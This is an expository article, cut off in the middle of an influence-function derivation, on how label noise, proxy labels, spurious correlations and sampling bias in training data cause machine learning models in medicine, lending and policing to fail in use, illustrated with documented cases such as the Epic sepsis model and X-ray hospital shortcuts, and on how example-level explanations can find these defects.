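# Data defects behind machine learning failures in high-stakes use, and how to find them with example-level explanations

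## How flawed data produce a model that passes its tests and fails in use

Supervised learning builds a predictive program, called a model, from past cases with recorded outcomes. Each case, or example, pairs an input $x$ with a label $y$. In medicine, the input may be a chest X-ray and the label "pneumonia" or "healthy". In lending, the input may be an application form and the label "repaid" or "defaulted". Hospitals, banks, police forces and welfare agencies use such models to sort new cases before anyone knows the outcome. When one of these models fails in use, the cause is often a data defect, a flaw in the training data that teaches the model something false or leaves out something it needs.

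A model contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, written $\theta$. A loss function $\ell$ assigns each example a penalty, small when the model's prediction agrees with the label and large when it does not. Training is a search for the parameters that make the average penalty over $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

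The loss formula includes the recorded inputs and labels but not the illness itself, so a rule that reproduces the labels for a bad reason has the same low loss as one that does so for a good reason.

A model might simply memorise its examples, so developers split the data at random, train on one part (the training set) and measure accuracy, the share of correct predictions, on the other (the test set). Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the random split makes both parts follow the same distribution. A high test score is therefore good evidence that the model will predict well on new cases from the same source, but much weaker evidence that it will do so at another hospital or for applicants the bank used to turn away.

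### Four kinds of defect

A dataset has label noise if, for some example $i$, the recorded label $y_i$ differs from the true label $y_i^*$ (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023). The noise is random if every label has the same chance of being wrong, as when a clerk occasionally presses the wrong key. It is systematic if the chance depends on the true class or on the case itself, as when radiologists tend to miss pneumonia in lungs with old scars. Labels can also become outdated. *AQuA*, Goswami and colleagues' benchmark for methods that detect wrong labels, gives the example of sepsis, whose clinical definition has changed so often that many older annotations no longer match the guidelines. It also cites an estimate that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten commonly used benchmark datasets.

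A proxy label is a recorded quantity $z$ that stands in for the quantity $y$ that matters. Even if every $z$ is accurate, $P(z \mid x)$ differs from $P(y \mid x)$, often by more for some people than for others. A health system that wants to find patients in need of care may train a model on the cost of their care because it has those records, but a sick patient who cannot reach a clinic costs little. Past decisions are another common proxy. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), a credit-assessment practitioner reported that insurers' past rulings on claims served as ground truth for a model, although 10–15% of them were inaccurate and could not be corrected later.

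A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the data but not in the task itself. For example, if one hospital places a metal tag on X-rays of its sickest patients, the tag is correlated with severe illness but is not a sign of it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) measures the strength of such a correlation as $\alpha = P(a = y)$, where the irrelevant attribute $a$ and the label $y$ are each $-1$ or $+1$. If both are balanced, the attribute carries no information about the label at $\alpha = 0.5$ and predicts it almost perfectly when $\alpha$ is near 1. When $\alpha > 0.5$, examples with $a = y$ are the majority group and the rest are the minority group. A spurious correlation that a trained model relies on is called a shortcut.

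Sampling bias is a mismatch between the cases in the data and the cases the model will be used on: $P_{\text{data}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x, y)$. It arises in lending because a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, so its labelled data exclude rejected applicants. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a milder form from a harsher one. Let $s = 1$ if the bank accepted the applicant. In the milder form, acceptance depends only on the recorded attributes $x$, so $P(s \mid x, y) = P(s \mid x)$, and analysts can partly compensate by giving more weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones. In the harsher form, acceptance also depends on unrecorded information related to repayment, such as a court judgment that leads a loan officer to overrule the score, and reweighting cannot correct the resulting bias.

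Sometimes cases are missing because nobody could have recorded them. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports an example from a product owner in vehicle analytics. The most violent crashes destroy the car's recording hardware, so a team may study 10,000 crashes and still lack the worst tenth, which the product owner estimates accounts for 95% of fatal accidents.

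### From the defect to the wrong prediction

Large neural networks can fit a wrong label even among thousands of right ones, so the error can affect what the model learns. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of image collections with random ones and trained standard networks without changing the settings. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the networks fitted the random labels perfectly or nearly so. On ImageNet, with about a million pictures and a thousand classes, one reached 95.2% training accuracy. Networks can do this because they have enough capacity. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can reproduce any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ input values each. When they corrupted only a share of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted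 them all, and test error rose steadily with the share, reaching the 90% expected from guessing when every label was random.

*ChronoSelect* (2025) summarises earlier findings that networks learn the simple patterns in correctly labelled data first and fit contradictory labels later. Memorising those later labels does harm. In an experiment on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels, *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that penalising memorisation lowered accuracy on the wrongly labelled training examples, left it high on the rest and improved the test result. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks that had memorised the same random labels still differed substantially on new images. These findings concern random noise, but a network can learn a consistent error early, as it would any other simple pattern. If radiologists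 consistently record scarred, infected lungs as healthy, the network can learn that a scar means healthy and apply that rule to every new patient with a scar.

A proxy label causes errors even when training is flawless. If a model predicts healthcare cost as a proxy for medical need, even the best possible predictor gives low priority to a sick patient who cannot reach a clinic, because that patient's care costs little. With sampling bias, the training loss doesn't measure errors on the cases missing from the data. The model extrapolates to those cases from other people, and there are no training examples to correct its mistakes.

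Models come to rely on spurious correlations because training finds some features more easily than others. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), following earlier work by Hermann and colleagues, separates a feature's predictivity, the fraction of examples in which its sign matches the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract and use it. Availability has no agreed mathematical definition, but it can have a large effect. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shah and colleagues combined a handwritten 0 or 1 and a photograph of a car or a truck into one image. Zero always appeared with a car and one with a truck, so either half gave the answer. Every network they trained used only the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change the predictions. Larger networks and several standard remedies did not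 help.

A model can learn a less reliable cue faster than a more reliable one if the less reliable cue has a stronger signal. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* uses a toy linear model with two inputs, a genuine sign of disease, $\beta_c y$, and an irrelevant attribute, $\beta_s a$. Here $y$ is the label, the $\beta$s are the signal strengths, and $\alpha$ is the share of cases in which the attribute matches the label. If training starts from zero, each weight at first grows in proportion to its input's average product with the label, which is $\beta_c$ for the genuine sign and $\beta_s(2\alpha - 1)$ for the attribute. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the attribute's weight grows faster if its signal is more than 1.25 times as strong, even though the attribute is wrong in one case out of ten and the genuine sign never is. The signal from a bright metal tag that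 always has the same shape could easily exceed that of a faint shadow on a lung by this much.

More data helps in some circumstances and hurts in others. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. An ideal learner picks the rule $p$ with the smallest total cost $L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$, where $L$ is the number of bits needed to write the rule down, $N$ the number of examples, and $D$ the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's errors cost. It follows that a complicated sound rule overtakes a simple shortcut only when

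$$N > \frac{L_{\text{sound}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{sound}}}$$

If the sound rule takes 10,000 more bits to write down and saves a tenth of a bit per example, the learner needs more than 100,000 examples to select it. But if a complicated cue, such as the combined traces that identify each hospital, also improves prediction within the data, a large enough $N$ will lead the learner to select that cue too. The model then becomes less fit for a new hospital as the dataset grows. In tests on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, the solutions appeared in the predicted order. Nobody knows $L$ and $D$ for a real set of X-rays, so the theory is better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

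Networks have a strong but not universal preference for easy cues. Each unit of a network applies a simple operation, called the activation function, to its input. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing this function could steer a network towards either half of a two-part image, but that with enough training the network came to rely mainly on the simpler half.

### Why a test set from the same source hides the defect

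Suppose half of a hospital's X-rays show sick patients, and a tag appears on 90% of sick patients' images and 10% of healthy patients' images. A model uses only the tag and predicts "sick" whenever it is present. A second hospital has the same mix of patients but tags every image.

| Group | Images, first hospital | Correct | Images, second hospital | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, tag | 450 | 450 | 500 | 500 |
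| Sick, no tag | 50 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Healthy, tag | 50 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Healthy, no tag | 450 | 450 | 0 | – |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 1,000 | 500 (50%) |

A random test set from the first hospital has roughly the same proportions as the training set, so the model scores about 90% on it. At the second hospital it labels every patient sick and scores 50%, no better than chance. The first hospital's test would also favor this model over one that relies on the lungs and is right 85% of the time at both hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the general problem with pictures of stars and moons, which a network could tell apart by shape, size or position. If the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, test scores cannot show which of the three rules the network uses.

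The model's average accuracy hides two groups on which it is always wrong: untagged sick patients and tagged healthy ones. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is therefore 0%. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured the same gap between average and worst-group accuracy in trained networks.

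| Task | Irrelevant attribute | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | Gender | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Negation words | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On the training data, the same networks were at least 99.9% accurate even in their worst groups. They had fitted the exceptions (only 56 of the 4,795 bird pictures showed a waterbird on land) without learning a rule that worked on new ones. Detecting this failure by comparing groups therefore requires test accuracy rather than training accuracy, and someone must have thought of the relevant attribute and recorded it. The groups must also be large enough. A test set of 200 X-rays from the first hospital, for example, would include only about ten untagged sick patients.

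Other defects also distort the test score. If random errors flip a share $\rho$ of the labels in a two-class test set, independently of the model's own mistakes, a model with true accuracy $A$ has a measured accuracy of $A(1-\rho) + (1-A)\rho$, so a perfect model appears to be 90% accurate when $\rho = 0.1$. Systematic errors reward a model for repeating them. If 5% of all cases are patients with infected, scarred lungs who are labeled healthy, a model that repeats the error can score 100%, while one that diagnoses those patients correctly can score at most 95%. When the label is a proxy, the test measures how well the model predicts the proxy. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that in lending, a test set of accepted applicants contains those the bank judged least risky, so accuracy on it overstates accuracy on all applicants.

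External validation means testing a model on data from a place or time that supplied no training data. Testing at the second hospital would have exposed the model's reliance on the tag, but testing at a third hospital that used the tag the same way as the first would have missed it.

### What practitioners report

Organisations seldom publish their data defects, so it is hard to know how often such defects reach working systems. The best-known evidence comes from Sambasivan and colleagues at Google Research, who interviewed 53 practitioners between May and July 2020 about how they handle data throughout a project. Of these, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West African countries. Their projects included cancer detection, loans, landslides and wildlife poaching. From the interviews, the researchers developed the concept of a "data cascade", a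 chain of compounding events in which a problem with data causes harm downstream. They found that 92% of the interviewees had experienced at least one, and 45.3% two or more in a given project.

The most common kind of cascade, which 54.7% of practitioners described, arose when a system built on clean data was used in the messy physical world, and some of these took two to three years to appear. A second kind, which 43.4% described, began when developers made decisions about data without enough knowledge of the field. In one such case, patrollers disputed a model's predictions of where poachers would strike, and the team discovered that most past attacks were missing from its data. Practitioners had no direct measure of data quality, so they relied on accuracy and similar scores, which measure how well a model fits the data, including its defects.

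These percentages are shares of interviewees who described a cascade, not failure rates for models. The researchers recruited through professional networks and personal contacts, and pandemic travel limits kept them from watching anyone work. Their definition of a cascade also covers problems such as a camera moved by the wind, so the 92% doesn't estimate how common the four defects above are. I would put more weight on the mechanism, since interviewees in very different fields all described discovering problems late.

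Later studies, mostly European, suggest that the problem has persisted. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 185 practitioners in the European Union, recruited from November 2024. Of these, 43% reported problems with missing values, 41% with poor documentation, 33% with incorrect values and 30% with biased data. The most common reason for fixing data, named by 68%, was the effect on model performance metrics, which gives practitioners little incentive to look for defects that leave test scores unchanged or raise them. The sample grew by referral and leans towards very large organisations. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang, Groth and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 14 practitioners during 2025, likewise found that data quality work tended to be reactive and driven by audits.

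The most recent interviews concern what engineers do after a failure. Gopinath and colleagues spoke with 16 practitioners, mostly in the car industry, between April and June 2026. When a vehicle controlled by one large network does something wrong, engineers struggle to tell whether the camera image, the training data or the network's internals caused the error, so they resort to trial and error. One interviewee wanted to be able to trace from "decision to model to data".

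### Two ways to explain a single prediction

An example-level explanation is an attempt to trace one prediction to either the training examples or the parts of the input behind it. A training-example explanation ranks training examples by their effect on the prediction or their similarity to the input. Many methods rank them with an influence score, which estimates how the model's behaviour on that input would change if a training example had a different weight or were absent. A feature attribution instead scores each part of the input, and for images the scores are usually shown as a heat map.

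For the X-ray model, a feature attribution that works as intended would highlight the corner with the tag rather than the lungs. A reviewer could see this on a single image, without already suspecting the tags or having data from a second hospital. A training-example explanation for a healthy patient whom the model classifies as sick might list sick patients' scans that share a tag and little else, which is less direct evidence of the same problem. Training examples are more useful for finding wrong labels. If the scans behind a missed pneumonia include several infected lungs labeled healthy, the reviewer has found both the error and the records to correct. Training examples may also help reveal sampling bias, when the closest ones for a young patient all come from elderly patients.

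Proxy labels are the hardest defect to find with either feature-level or example-level explanations. If a model predicts cost of care as a proxy for medical need, the explanations will identify sensible-looking features, such as earlier admissions, and patients whose records are accurate. The flaw is the choice of label, and a reviewer has to know what the label column stands for before an explanation can reveal it.

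## Documented failures and the defects behind them

### Labels that measured the wrong thing

A widely used commercial algorithm predicted the cost of care when it should have predicted the need for it. Health systems in the United States used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the country each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm while it was in use. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, while enrolment for those between the 55th and 96th percentiles depended on input from their doctor.

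The risk score predicted cost. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because access to care is unequal, so Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures don't measure what happened to the people who went without that help.

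Cost looked like a good stand-in for health by some measures of accuracy. The researchers found the defect by comparing the algorithm's scores with a second label, signs of uncontrolled illness, separately for Black and white patients. Few outsiders can make this comparison because companies usually keep such algorithms and their training data private.

A second proxy label affected a model for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, whose software 56% of US hospitals and health systems used, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model computes a risk score every 15 to 20 minutes during a hospital stay and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University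 of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the shortfall to how Epic's developers defined sepsis. They used billing codes to decide which patients had it, and hospitals bill inconsistently. The developers also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The label therefore recorded which cases clinicians noticed and when, but hospitals wanted warnings of cases that clinicians might miss.

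The inputs made this worse, because they included treatments. An order for antibiotics predicts a sepsis diagnosis very well, but by then the doctor already suspects sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs reveal the answer through information that would not be available when a prediction is useful. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect in 77,582 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded predictions made after the first sign of treatment. The last restriction matters because treatment or testing began before the patient met the criteria in 84.8% of the stays with sepsis.

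The cause remains partly in dispute. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the 2021 study. Singh said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of when sepsis begins, but was not wrong. After the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations, with different workflows, had published evidence that patients benefited. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) names three possible contributors to the model's poor results: antibiotics among the inputs, non-clinical outcome labels, and limited ability to generalise between hospitals.

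In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital system can adjust to its own records. Across four US health systems and 227,091 patient visits, Wong, Currey and colleagues found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. The new model kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

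A better label for sepsis is hard to find. The 2026 study used Sepsis-3, a consensus definition based on organ damage and suspected infection. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average they chose a time seven hours before Sepsis-3 onset, so a model that predicts that onset perfectly could still warn too late.

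### Asthma as a sign of low risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project involving several US institutions. The project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a fixed weight. A third method, less accurate than the networks, produced rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

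The rule that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia was medically wrong but matched the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. The label recorded deaths after treatment, but the project used it as a proxy for risk before treatment decisions. Hospitals using a model with this rule might have sent these patients home. An ordinary test set could not have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients in it had received the same care.

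The team could have repaired the asthma error in the neural networks in ways such as retraining them without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received more aggressive care, the networks might have rated them as low risk too. The team instead used logistic regression, in which they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

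Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate kind of readable model on data from 14,199 of the patients. Its prediction is a sum of separate terms:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $E[y]$ is its predicted average, $g$ is a fixed function that converts a probability into a score, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. Each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the score, and each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of inputs. A doctor can inspect every curve and redraw or delete a bad one. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression.

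In the curves, asthma again seemed to lower the risk of death. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, and the researchers suspected the same cause. An odd flat stretch in the heart rate curve led them to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Whoever entered the data had apparently coded all normal rates as zero. These curves explain the whole model rather than one prediction, and to recognize the asthma pattern as an error, a reader has to know that asthma is dangerous in a patient with pneumonia.

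### Hospital and scanner signals in X-rays

The best-documented shortcuts in medicine come from X-ray models. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) describes networks trained on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested on X-rays from Indiana. The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a network could predict pneumonia fairly well just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

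To test whether the networks exploited this difference, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two sources varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
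| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on data from the hospitals it was trained on. On the Indiana data, it scored worse with every uneven split of cases between the training hospitals than with the even split.

The researchers trained another network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image to mark left or right, which suggested that the token helped identify the hospital. The pneumonia network could have used the same cue, but these heat maps don't show whether it did. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty.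 The researchers also looked through the images and found that the emergency department's scanners stored X-rays with inverted colours, which was another cue.

Other defects may have contributed to the gap. The Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sources. The Indiana result is also imprecise, because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. These were research models in a simulated screening task, so researchers found the defect before any patient depended on them.

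Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, found a shortcut without data from a second hospital. They trained a model on hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, and it detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They could also identify the scanner model from the same images, with an AUC of 1.00. To see how much the fracture score depended on such signals, they built test sets that matched each patient with a fracture to a similar patient without one. Matching on age and sex lowered the AUC only to 0.76, and adding symptoms and body mass index lowered it to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital variables such as scanner, department and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, no better than guessing.

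Models don't always learn a shortcut of this kind. When a hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues was given the same test, its AUC stayed at 0.99, although there were fewer variables on which to match patients. That team had twice as many training images, cropped them to the hip joint and kept them at a much higher resolution. The Mount Sinai model used small images, which the researchers condensed further into ten numbers. It may have relied on the scanner partly because fine fracture lines had disappeared.

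During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams took positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so a model could predict the diagnosis perfectly from any consistent difference between the sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system with 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images, whose positives and negatives came from a single region, also did badly on outside data.

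The researchers then used explanations to find the cause. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted left–right markers, and some highlighted arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers also trained networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they added or removed markers too. To test whether the markers affected the predictions, the researchers swapped them between positive and negative images, which changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size.

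They also warn that testing on outside data can miss a shortcut that works in both the training data and the outside data. Their networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, so either could be such a shortcut.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* describes a later search for shortcuts in the data themselves. It used networks, each trained to detect one irrelevant property. If a network can separate positive from negative images by that property, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three supplied the positive images for the Spanish dataset on which DeGrave and colleagues'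 models had learned shortcuts, so finding no differences in sharpness or contrast does not rule out other cues.

### Silence that predicts a diagnosis

Similar defects have turned up in speech recordings used to train models that detect depression, Parkinson's disease and other conditions. Liu and colleagues had earlier detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of recordings in one well-known dataset. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) looked for the same problem in five other datasets. They removed the speech from each recording, joined the remaining parts and trained a classifier on the result. They trained other classifiers on the first second of each recording, which often contains no speech from the patient, and on the full recording.

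The table gives results for one of the three sets of sound features tested, on recordings without noise reduction. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found. Here it is averaged over the classes, weighted by class size. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Dataset | Task | First second | Silence only | Full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired speech muscles) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
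| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The UCLASS result shows that background sound can identify the recording site. It doesn't concern diagnosis, because everyone in the dataset stutters. But if one site records more patients than another, a model could use background sound as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

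The evidence is strongest for TORGO, where classification worked better with silence than with speech. A feature attribution method indicated that the classifier relied mainly on loudness, which depends on the microphone's position and settings. But after Jouaiti and Ma gave all the recordings the same average volume, silence still yielded a score of 0.92, so removing the plausible cue that the explanation had identified did not remove the shortcut.

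The other results are weaker. In the depression dataset, 76% of participants were not depressed, so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66, not far below 0.74. For MDVR-KCL, silence in the raw recordings was nearly useless, but it reached 0.87 with noise reduction and a different set of features. The test groups were also tiny. TORGO's had three people, a fifth of its 15 speakers. Because dysarthria affects breathing, the gaps between words may also contain some real signs of illness. Jouaiti and Ma do not claim that all the accuracy came from irrelevant cues, and they did not identify the exact sources.

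### Faces missing from the training data

Face recognition systems, which police increasingly use, are worse at recognising women and Black people, as Obermeyer and colleagues note in reviewing earlier tests. The probable defect is sampling bias. Kusner and Loftus (2020) argue in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that if software struggles to detect Black people's faces, its developers probably trained it mostly on images of white people. This is an inference from the errors, because outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial system's training images.

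Police in the United States have arrested innocent people after false face recognition matches. Biased training data are at most one of several causes of these arrests. A blurred camera image can produce a false match for anyone, and a false match leads to an arrest only if officers act on it without enough other evidence.

### Bad data at the time of use

A model with sound training data can still fail if its inputs are stale or missing when it makes a prediction. For example, if a patient's record shows yesterday's blood pressure, the model's score may not reflect the patient's current condition. Correcting the training set would not fix this problem, and a list of influential training examples would not reveal it.

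The second version of the Epic model is similarly limited. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour of a visit if the patient's blood count has not yet arrived, and Epic advises hospitals to disregard them. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore had to exclude between 9.8% and 30.1% of visits with sepsis, depending on the site, so the AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 do not cover many of the patients who fell ill fastest.

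Patients can change even when a model's inputs are current. In April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the first Epic model because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new disease may have made the model less accurate. Another explanation it offers is that even accurate alerts become disruptive when a hospital is short of resources.

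### How the defects came to light

| System | What first exposed the defect | Already in use? | Part played by explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care management | Outside audit | Yes | None |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Outside audit | Yes | None |
| Face recognition | Outside tests by sex and race | Yes | None |
| Pneumonia X-rays | Data from another hospital | No | Suggested one cue |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Data from other hospitals | No | Identified several cues |
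| Hip fractures | Matched test set | No | None |
| Clinical speech | Test on silence | No | Suggested one cue, incompletely |
| Pneumonia risk and asthma | Readable rules | No | Found the defect |

In one of the eight cases, the first evidence of the defect came from an explanation, which described the whole model rather than a single prediction. Outside audits exposed three of the other defects, data from new hospitals exposed two, and specially designed tests on existing data exposed two. In three of these seven cases, feature-level explanations helped researchers work out what the model might be using.

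These counts probably understate how often explanations find defects, because a developer who finds and fixes a flaw before release has little reason to report it. People outside the company that built the model found all three defects that reached working systems. None of the eight discoveries began with a training-example explanation.

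## Computing which training examples shaped a prediction

One way to measure a training example's effect on a prediction is to work out what the model would do without that example. Suppose the X-ray model wrongly calls a sick patient healthy. If a second model, trained on every scan but one, comes closer to the right answer, the missing scan contributed to the error. Write $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ for a training example, $z_{\text{test}}$ for the case under review, and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ for the parameters that training finds without $z_i$. The effect of removing the example is then

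$$\ell(\hat\theta_{-i}; z_{\text{test}}) - \ell(\hat\theta; z_{\text{test}})$$

If this is positive, the loss rises without the example, so the example was helping. If it is negative, the example was doing harm.

Leave-one-out retraining computes this difference directly. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that it works for any kind of model and is simple enough to explain to a layperson. But scoring the whole training set takes $n + 1$ training runs. At an hour per run, 100,000 scans would take more than eleven years of computing, although the runs can be done in parallel.

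A second difficulty with neural networks is that two runs on the same data produce different models, because each run starts from different random parameters and sees the examples in a different order. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured this noise in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* with 12,000 training runs, 40 on each of 300 random halves of the CIFAR-10 pictures. For the median test picture, the variance between runs on the same half was 3.43 times the variance from switching halves. A single picture has a far smaller effect than half the dataset, so a reviewer would have to average over a great many runs to detect it.

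### Influence functions

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) avoids retraining the model by adapting a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s. The method changes an example's weight very slightly instead of deleting the example, and calculates how the trained parameters would respond.

Let $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(\theta; z_i)$ be the average training loss, and give example $z_i$ an extra weight $\epsilon$:

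$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon\, \ell(\theta; z_i)$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ this is the original model. At $\epsilon = -1/n$ the extra term cancels the example's share of the average, which amounts to deleting the example.

At a minimum, the gradient (the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter, written $\nabla$) is zero, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla \ell(\hat\theta_\epsilon; z_i) = 0$$

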